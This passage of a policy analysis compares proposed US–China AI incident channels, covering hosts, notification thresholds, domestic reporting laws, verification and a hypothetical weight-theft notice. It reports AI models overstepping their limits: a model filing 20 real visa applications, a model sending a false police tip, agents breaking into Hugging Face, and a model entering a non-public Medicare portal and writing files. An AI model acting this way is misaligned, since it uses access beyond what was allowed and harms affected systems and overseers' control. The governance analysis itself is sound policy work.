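The channel would carry only factual, technical information about risks that both countries share, such as misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Officials would not use it to trade intelligence, argue about AI policy or assign blame. All notices would be voluntary, and Elmgren and Koh avoid the phrase "incident reporting" because it sounds like a regulatory duty. Similarly, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies the channel that Trump and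 Xi announced as a voluntary confidence-building measure, with no means of enforcement or verification.

Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers that would govern when and how the two sides use the channel. Their preview doesn't list the tiers, but it draws on three concepts from the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of leading AI developers. These are information sharing (an informal, continuing exchange), incident reporting (a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria), and incident response. If the tiers follow these concepts, the lowest would cover routine exchanges, the middle would cover notices about particular incidents, and the highest would cover contact while the two governments dealt with an emergency.

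Elmgren and Koh want routine exchanges to keep the channel "operationally warm", much as treaty notifications gave the 1987 centers regular practice. Voluntary exchanges are a weaker substitute for those notifications, because either government could let them lapse without breaking a promise. The preview gives no staff numbers and doesn't mention a round-the-clock watch, so the center as described could have a director and a deputy but nobody on duty overnight.

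The duties are light partly because a heavier agreement would invite bargaining. Elmgren and Koh note that China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier bilateral arrangements, and they think the best protection is for both governments to want the channel for their own reasons. They see signs of this in Beijing, where Xi has called for systems to warn of technological risks and the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese officials seem to take AI accidents seriously, but this doesn't show that they want to tell the United States about them.

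### A standing dialogue

Godek and Elmgren start from meetings instead of messages. Elmgren helped write both proposals, so they aren't really rivals, but they would create different institutions. Their AI Risk and Incident Dialogue would borrow from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement and have four functions:

- developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's AI rules
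- establishing procedures for incident notifications
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

The review function is the most distinctive. After an incident, officials could work out why a warning arrived late or why the other side misread it. The yearly meetings of the 1987 centers cover much less.

Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, an earlier series of high-level US–China talks. Its military and non-military subgroups would bring together technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Including industry is sensible because companies build the leading models and will often know first when one goes wrong. Problems with military AI in the physical world, such as a stray drone, would go to the existing defense channels, including the maritime talks and the Defense Telephone Link.

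The exchange of best practices that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend would do even less at first. It might include a commitment to get in touch between meetings about anything urgent, but that would help little unless each side knew whom to call and that person answered at night. MacCarthy and Schonander reject industry analyst Paul Triolo's idea for a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft, because they think the two governments must first rebuild some trust.

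The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, emphasizes practice. As the September summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". This is good advice for every design discussed here. Ruhl hopes an AI line will help build a shared culture of using hotlines, and Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges for much the same reason.

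Some of this habit already exists outside government. In spring 2026, Steve Kelly of the institute, Elmgren, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network went to China to discuss loss of control (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026, *Ahead of Beijing*). Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. Camp and Bachman propose involving more scientists in such talks and having US national laboratories organize some of them. Unofficial contacts can be valuable, as they were before Milley's call in 2020, but a visiting researcher can't tell Beijing what an American military drone is doing.

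### The designs compared

| | Ruhl | Jiang | Cantwell | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1963 hotline and 1971 accidents agreement | Military hotline | Washington–Moscow hotline | 1987 centers | 1998 US–China maritime talks |
| Host | A new line or the existing hotlines | Armed forces | Not reported | State Department with CAISI; Foreign Ministry with the CAC | Coordinating group under appointed representatives |
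| Staffing | Not specified | Not reported | Not reported | State Department director and CAISI deputy; no watch specified | Officials, industry and cybersecurity representatives in subgroups |
| Scope | Civilian and military AI | Military AI incidents | Malfunctions, loss of control and other serious threats to security | Urgent shared risks, but not clearly hostile acts by a state | Civilian and military AI risks and incidents |
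| Duty or choice to notify | Choice in emergencies; possible duty for training runs and new military systems | Choice | Choice | Choice | For the dialogue to settle |
| Routine traffic | Possible advance notices | Not reported | Not reported | Regular non-emergency exchanges | Routine information sharing |

### Standing office or periodic meeting

A complete system needs both an office and meetings, so the disagreement is mainly about which to build first.

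Kimmel, a former US diplomat, would start with a working group and worries that an AI hotline could go unused, as the Defense Telephone Link did during the balloon incident. To find out what a dialogue could achieve, Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial AI talks to rate 12 possible topics. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive discussion: nuclear risk and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The panel was small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, and it rated topics for a dialogue, not an incident channel.

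The software result is still useful because people constantly find software flaws. Notices about flaws in programs that both countries use could give an AI channel the regular work it would otherwise lack. But a notice sent before a fix was ready would also show the receiver where to attack, so governments would probably have to wait.

Meetings are easy to cancel. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China canceled the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, which Godek and Elmgren would also adapt for AI, and meetings under the maritime agreement. The maritime talks resumed in 2024, but they could not have helped with an incident in the meantime.

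A change of government can also end a dialogue, as happened to the Geneva channel when the American administration changed in 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the channel's reliance on generalist diplomats and White House officials, who lacked both technical capacity and authority over leading models. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same American delegation as a team of technical experts and say the two sides were mismatched because China sent political and foreign policy officials. Both accounts may be partly right, since the American delegation's leaders, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, specialized in technology policy, not in testing models.

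A permanent office is harder to lose in this way, and the nuclear center has worked under every president since Reagan. American officials may want to combine an office with a dialogue, since Lonergan describes their September proposal as a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents. Elmgren and Koh likewise suggest putting their channel within or beside the dialogue.

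The cheapest way to begin would be to add AI to the duties of the existing American center, keep CAISI staff on call, and have the participants in the dialogue write message formats one at a time. The 1987 centers also got most of their formats after they opened.

### Civilian or military host

Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because they think political disputes are especially likely to disrupt contact between armed forces. China's refusal to take Austin's call in 2023 supports their view, but other evidence is less clear. In 2022 China suspended climate and law enforcement talks as well as military ones, according to Kimmel, and in 2001 its Foreign Ministry kept the US ambassador waiting. Russia's center has a military host and still exchanges launch notices. A firm commitment to send particular messages seems to protect a channel better than a civilian host does.

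A better argument for civilian hosts is that they are closer to the companies. Asia Society says CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI among the companies that let it evaluate their systems. If a commercial model escaped its developer's control, a military host would have to ask CAISI or the company what was happening, although the armed forces would know most about a malfunctioning drone.

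Godek and Elmgren's division between military and civilian subgroups reflects this, but it could cause confusion in an emergency. An AI agent attacking a port's computers might look civilian to one government and military to the other. A safer design would have one office in each capital receive every message and immediately copy it to both civilian and military specialists, as the nuclear center already does with treaty notices.

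CAISI may be a less dependable partner than Elmgren and Koh's design requires. Asia Society reports that the White House pushed out CAISI's new head in April 2026, four days into the job, and that officials reportedly told the center in June to pause publication of its evaluations. CAISI can't control a model's release, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. Its assessments of Chinese models could also make it an awkward diplomatic partner for Beijing.

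CAISI doesn't have all the relevant expertise either. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024 to see whether they could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. If China warned an American duty officer about a model that could help build such weapons, the officer would also need to contact that agency.

China has a similar problem. Asia Society finds that the Chinese bodies that know the most about the technology often lack authority, and that none has clear authority to evaluate frontier models. An American official could get a quick answer from a Chinese ministry and still not know whether anyone qualified had looked at the question.

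Even if both countries chose foreign ministries, Beijing would have to pick a department. The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control has formal responsibility for AI as well as for nuclear weapons and missiles, AsiaOne reports. Its head, Sun Xiaobo, is also the ministry's AI coordinator and co-chaired AI talks with Britain, according to Elmgren and Koh. That makes the department the obvious partner for a center on the 1987 model. But the ministry's department for North American and Oceanian affairs led the Chinese side in Geneva.

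Asia Society doubts that an arms control framework would suit talks about testing and releasing models, because so much money is at stake. That objection is weaker for an incident channel, which wouldn't restrict anyone's products. The choice of department could also affect whether China answers. Staff in the arms control department would have some reason to treat a warning as a technical matter. Officials in the department for North America, which manages relations with Washington, might be quicker to show displeasure by not answering.

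### Hostile acts by a state

Elmgren and Koh would leave "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" to other mechanisms. Jiang's hotline is meant for moments when one country may suspect the other of an attack. Cantwell's triggers cover any serious AI incident that threatens either country's security, which could include a deliberate attack.

There are good reasons to exclude hostile acts from the channel. The 2016 exchange about the American election showed how little a channel achieves when one government makes an accusation and the other denies it. Kimmel also cites the 2015 agreement in which Washington and Beijing pledged not to conduct or support the cyber theft of trade secrets with the intent of giving their companies a commercial advantage. The agreement was short-lived, and neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". Frequent accusations would also give Beijing an easy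 excuse to stop answering.

But officials can't apply such a rule in the first hour of an incident, when nobody knows who is responsible. An AI agent that breaks into a power company might belong to a criminal gang, a careless laboratory or an intelligence service. Elmgren and Koh's wording works fairly well here because it excludes only clear cases, so an ambiguous incident would stay within the channel's scope until somebody traced it to a state.

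It is harder to predict what governments would choose to send. If one government suspected the other of an attack, it would have good reason to say nothing. To avoid retaliation for an attack it had ordered, Beijing or Washington might well send Jiang's message that the operation was "unauthorized".

Theft of model weights is an especially awkward case. Elmgren and Koh include theft by third parties, but Asia Society notes broad and long-standing American concern about Chinese theft of intellectual property. If an American company lost its weights and suspected a Chinese agency, Washington would have to decide whether to warn the possible thief. It would probably wait until it had ruled Beijing out. If criminals were responsible, they might have spread the model around the world by then.

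Restricting what governments say might work better than excluding a class of incidents. Each government could describe what happened and explain what its own systems did, but it could not use the channel to accuse the other. Accusations would go through embassies or leaders. Armitage's message of September 11, 2001, would have met this test, since he explained the American alert and made no claim about Russia. Beijing could likewise state that it had not ordered a drone to attack, and Washington could report an intrusion without naming a suspect.

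## What AI incident notifications would need that missile notifications already had

Whichever design Washington and Beijing choose, the duty officers will need information to send. This was easy for missile tests because the Pentagon planned each launch and knew the date and place in advance, and the other side's satellites could confirm both. An AI incident often surprises even the company that caused it. The government may hear about it weeks later or not at all, and a rival government has few ways to check what it is told.

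### Deciding what counts as an incident

A missile launch either happens or it doesn't, so the 1988 negotiators never had to decide how serious a test must be to require notification. AI incidents range from a chatbot's mistake to an attack on a power grid, and existing definitions differ widely on how serious an event must be to count as an incident.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI news with a very low threshold. The monitor labels an event an incident if an AI system led to harm, and a hazard if one plausibly could. The OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) counts news that the two governments were considering AI talks as a hazard. That threshold may suit a researcher collecting cases, but it would be useless to a watch officer.

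Elmgren and Koh set a much higher threshold, requiring a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This would keep trivial messages off the channel. They clearly mean to include stolen models, but a stolen model does no harm until someone uses it, so the duty officer would have to predict the damage before deciding whether to send a notification.

In October, the US government published its own definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for companies that train or test AI agents. The guidance comes from the federal agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cyber defense (CISA). It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Events in which a hacker steered the agent don't qualify.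 Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

Hoefer's example involves the State Department, which also hosts the nuclear center. Anthropic told a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Engineers can learn a lot from an episode like this, but it doesn't call for an urgent notification to Beijing. The definition also leaves out theft and deliberate misuse, which were Bessent's main concerns in May.

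Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, offer something closer to a usable rule. They ask eight questions in order:

1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Is it within scope? (Military uses are not.)
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related events?
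5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries need to work together to stop it spreading?
7. Will any irreversible harm reach other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a risk that other developers or countries share?

A yes to the third question triggers an international alert at once. Gomez and Machado don't require confirmed harm first, because a developer who discovers a theft will probably never see what the thieves do with the model. This also makes the duty officer's job much easier, because the officer has to establish a fact, whether someone has copied the weights, rather than judge how serious the incident is. However, the second question would exclude a stray military drone, and a literal reading of "loss of control" could include the visa forms.

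An undated policy memo, *Incident reporting*, proposes numerical criteria instead. The US and China would report incidents such as a disruption of critical infrastructure lasting over an hour, and each report would be due within 48 hours. Numerical criteria are easy to apply, even in the middle of the night. But 48 hours is far too slow for the emergency that worries the experts quoted by AsiaOne, in which one government might have minutes to judge whether the other had attacked it.

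Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that the two governments don't have to trust each other before they set up an alert system, only acknowledge that they share some vulnerabilities. The same was true of missile launch notifications, and the theft of model weights by criminals looks like the best place to try this approach with AI. An agreed list of three or four specific events would be more useful than a general definition that took years to negotiate.

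### Finding out that something happened

Nuclear notices came from the body that understood the activity and was responsible for it, whereas private companies build and run the leading AI models. Al-Sayed (2026) treats this as a basic limitation of the 1987 model in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Al-Sayed argues that an AI version would be "pointless" unless governments also regulate the companies, and notes that some recent hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported themselves.

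The reporting laws give Al-Sayed's argument a lot of support. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, no federal law clearly requires American companies to report an AI agent that breaks out of its limits, so most of the duties come from the states. These rules and their European and Chinese counterparts cover different people and run on very different clocks:

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
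|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Frontier AI developers | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| US federal practices of October 2026 | Nobody; reporting is voluntary | None that binds a company |
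| China's cybersecurity incident rules, from November 2025 | Network operators, for the more serious incidents | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others |

The thresholds matter more than the deadlines. California's law counts the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. Criminals could therefore steal a company's best model, and the company would have no duty under these laws to tell anyone until somebody was hurt or killed. Gomez and Machado warn about this kind of rule because it may be too late to contain the model by the time the harm is confirmed.

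European rules have a similar problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably leaves out a hack that injures nobody and disrupts no critical infrastructure. The European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidance, but that guidance isn't binding. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific and gives these developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. On paper, the EU could learn that an American company's weights had been stolen before the US government did.

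The White House has started to fill the gap. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the president's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process. If the State Department hosts the channel, incident reports will have to pass between departments, as notices of missile tests already do, before they reach Beijing.

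China's cyber incident reporting rules apply to network operators, who are usually the victims, rather than to model developers. Beijing should therefore hear quickly about a serious AI attack on a Chinese power company, but not necessarily about a Chinese laboratory that has lost control of an agent. The 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents, but listing them doesn't establish what developers must report or when. Even with a one-hour domestic deadline, Washington might not hear within a day, because someone would have to approve sharing the information with a foreign government.

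These deadlines don't help if nobody notices the incident. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all the delay came before the company knew. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after the Hugging Face hack, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

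Matias and Zhang are more worried about models that anyone can download. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals ran that worm on stolen computers, the model's developer would see nothing, so a law aimed at developers would produce no report. Even when a company controls the model, it may be unclear who should report an incident. A federal workshop of more than 400 people in May listed how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

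Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that this could cause confusion. They still want to start now, because a channel costs little and takes time to set up, and mature reporting systems may take too long to develop. Theirs is the stronger argument, and Al-Sayed's own article adds to it. A short, fixed form might force governments to think through technical and organizational questions they have avoided, since a field that an official can't fill in reveals a gap in domestic law.

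But Al-Sayed is right about what to expect in the meantime. Each government should tell the other that its notices cover only what companies have reported. Otherwise Beijing could mistake American silence for concealment when Washington hadn't heard about the incident.

### Checking a notice

Radar crews can expose a false launch notice within days, but a false AI notice might stand for years. This is partly because, as former national security adviser Jake Sullivan explains in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, missiles and warheads have signatures that others can detect, while it is hard even to work out everything a particular algorithm can do.

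The receiving government sometimes holds part of the evidence. If an American agent breaks into a Chinese network, the Chinese servers may have recorded it. A notice that gives the times and internet addresses lets Chinese technicians check it against their own logs, much as early-warning crews check a launch against the announced area. The technicians may also find something the sender left out or didn't know.

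This doesn't work for an incident that stays inside the sender's country. The evidence of a theft is mostly on the victim company's servers, and a malfunction in a laboratory may leave no trace outside it. The October guidance asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face hack. American officials could later show parts of such records to Chinese experts, perhaps in the post-incident reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose. That might persuade the experts, but too late to affect decisions during the incident.

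Notices would be safer if they were useful even to a receiver that doesn't believe them. An engineer can act on "Check these addresses in your logs" without trusting the sender. "We did not intend this" is much weaker, though a government may still want it on the record. A government that asks the other side to look for a real intrusion also takes a risk if it is lying about the rest.

### What a notice can reveal

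Bessent, quoted by Lonergan, has described the American aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". The 1988 launch agreement, however, worked partly because it required little transparency. When a government announced a submarine's missile test, it could give the launch location as a quarter of an ocean.

AI incident notifications are harder to keep both vague and useful than missile notifications. If Washington warns that a stolen model can break into hospital networks, it reveals to Beijing how capable American models are. If it explains which software flaw an escaped agent used, it also shows the reader how to exploit that flaw. A warning about a model that helps with weapons has the same problem, because the details that would help a defender would often help an attacker too.

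The sender also has to worry about readers at home. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may record what failed and what the engineers knew and when, which would be valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The criminal risk may be smaller than that suggests. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. But lawsuits and embarrassment are still good reasons for a company to say as little as possible, particularly if it expects the report to reach Beijing.

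The simplest solution is to write two documents. The company would give its own government a full report, and the duty officer would send the other country a much shorter notice that omits the company's name and the technical cause. The rule that messages between the nuclear centers stay confidential would also be worth copying.

Al-Sayed objects to this kind of arrangement because a channel between states can hide failures for which the developer is responsible. This is a real danger if the short notice replaces the full report. American regulators and courts, rather than a foreign ministry in Beijing, should hold an American company to account, and they need the full report whatever Washington sends to China.

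### Messages for an ordinary week

With so few real incidents to report, the two offices would need something else to practice on. I expect advance warnings of risky tests to work badly for this, even though they are the obvious AI counterpart of launch notices and models caused several of the 2026 incidents during training or evaluation. Companies test models constantly and wouldn't want a competitor to know their schedules. More fundamentally, a company that thinks its test might reach Chinese networks should fix the test instead of announcing it.

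Documents about evaluation and safety practice are a better start. The October guidance is labeled for unrestricted sharing, so the American office could send it to Beijing on its first day and add the New York and Illinois laws when they take effect. China could send its own rules in return. Much of this would already be public, but the translators would learn each other's vocabulary and find out early that "incident" or "loss of control" means something different in the other country.

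Near misses would be more informative. The October guidance treats them as a separate category and asks companies to share them with the government. Experts could learn which safeguards fail repeatedly from a yearly summary of the types of near miss in each country, without names. Either government might choose to leave out the worst ones without the other knowing.

Notices of software flaws could give the channel many more messages, but Chinese rules from 2021 restrict sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. Beijing would have to send such notices itself or change the rules.

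Drills are the most useful candidate because they test whether the receiving office can find someone to check a report, which documents don't. Four times a year, one office could send a message, clearly marked as an exercise, reporting, for example, that an American AI agent had entered a provincial hospital network. The other office would have to find an engineer who could check the hospital's logs, and both sides would record how long it took.

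If each government also sent a short status report every month, that would make 24 reports a year. Four drills with a message in each direction would add eight messages, and a dozen policy documents would bring the total to 44. An AI office would still handle far fewer messages than the nuclear center, and nearly all of them would be line tests, but its staff would know whom to call.

### A sample notice

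The notice below is hypothetical. The model theft it describes has not happened, and neither government has adopted this format. The reference code comes from New START, and several fields, including the containment status and follow-up measures, come from the *Incident reporting* memo.

| Field | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|
| Reference | EXAMPLE ONLY 27-0003/1 |
| Type of notice | First report: theft of model weights |
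| Sent | March 14, 2027, 06:20 UTC |
| What happened | An unknown party copied the complete weights of an advanced AI model from a company in the United States. |
| When | Between March 9 and March 11, 2027 |
| Who did it | Under investigation |
| Containment | Not contained. Copies may be outside the United States. |
| Risk to the receiver | The model can find and exploit flaws in common software. Operators of power, water and hospital networks should watch for unusual intrusions. |
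| Sender's own role | The US government did not order or approve the copying. |
| Action requested | Acknowledge receipt. Report any sign of the model in use, if willing. |
| Next update | Within 24 hours, even if there is nothing new |

A trained officer could fill in this form within an hour of hearing from the company, because it allows for facts that are still unknown. START's accident notices did too. The promise of another message within a day also gives Beijing less reason to read meaning into a few hours of silence.

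The notice leaves out the names of the company and the model, how the thieves got in, and the date the company discovered the theft. It deliberately omits the date because, if the thieves worked for the receiving government, the date would show that government how long the intrusion had gone unnoticed.

Officials in Washington would argue most over the line about the risk to the receiver. They could cut it to protect information about the model, but then Chinese network operators wouldn't know what to do with the warning. As a compromise, the two governments could agree in advance on a few broad categories, such as "cyber" or "biological", and let the sender name one without describing the model's capabilities.

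### A real case and a hypothetical one

A real 2026 intrusion and the hypothetical discovery of a theft show how much depends on the threshold. For both cases, the table gives what seems the most natural reading of each definition.

| Definition | Stolen weights (hypothetical) | Medicare portal (real) | Cryptographic weakness (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Hazard until harm follows | Probably a hazard | Probably a hazard |
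| US "control incident" | No, because people did it | Probably yes | No |
| California law | Only if someone is killed or injured | No | No |
| Elmgren and Koh | Yes, if the danger is urgent and large | No | No |
| Gomez and Machado | Yes, at once | Perhaps, as loss of control or a near miss | Doubtful |

In June, an OpenAI model that was researching Australian public healthcare costs during a performance evaluation got into parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that the government says were not public. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both said there was no evidence that it had reached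 patient records.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to June 18 and the notice to September 10. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, so nearly two-thirds of those 84 days had passed before the company knew. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that OpenAI then sent its warning to a public inbox. The Norwegian rocket letter of 1994 also failed to reach the people who needed it, although Norway, unlike OpenAI, sent its warning in good time. Officials' messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest that delays continued after OpenAI's email arrived.

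A staffed center would have settled where to send the notification. It could not have shortened the weeks before anyone noticed the incident, and it would have shortened the final month only if OpenAI had been willing to report before it finished investigating. OpenAI has since apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, this incident would not have justified a notice even if the portal had been Chinese, which seems like a mistake. The leader of a close American ally called the episode a hack. Chinese officials who found an American AI agent on a government server, perhaps writing files, would have much more reason to suspect an intelligence operation. An early message could prevent that suspicion, even though no patient was harmed.

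A better trigger for such cases would be the location of the event, which the 1971 rule on missile launches also depended on. Each government would notify the other whenever it learned that an AI agent from its country had entered the other government's non-public systems without instructions, however little damage the agent had done. The duty officer wouldn't need to judge how serious the event was.

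The intelligence agencies might strongly oppose this rule. Both countries presumably break into each other's systems on purpose. If Washington reported every accidental entry, Beijing could conclude that any intrusion without a notice was deliberate. That inference is useful with missiles, but here it might lead one or both governments to refuse the rule.

A discovery can be much harder to classify than an intrusion. Suppose an American company testing an unreleased model finds a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The company tells the US government first, then publishes a short statement that urges people to move to newer standards but doesn't name the algorithm or explain the method.

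The model has found something true about mathematics, as its developer would want. This would not be an AI incident in the usual sense, because no model has malfunctioned or escaped and no one has stolen or misused anything. But the discovery could matter far more to Beijing than a visit to a statistics portal. Chinese banks and ministries also rely on cryptography, and Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether American agencies could now read messages that had been safe a month earlier.

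The company's statement would be quite a good model for a notice to Beijing, because it explains how people can protect themselves without showing an attacker where to look. Washington could send the same few sentences privately before the company published them. The objections are that even a vague warning would start Chinese experts searching for the weakness, and that an intelligence agency might want to use it before its rivals fixed it.

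A duty to report discoveries like this would therefore be very hard to negotiate. An optional message, sent shortly before a public announcement, is more realistic. It would give the other government a few days to prepare its answer to frightened banks, and the sender would give up very little because the news would soon be public anyway. The message should have its own format, separate from the one for incidents, so that a government can warn of a dangerous discovery without seeming to admit that something went wrong.
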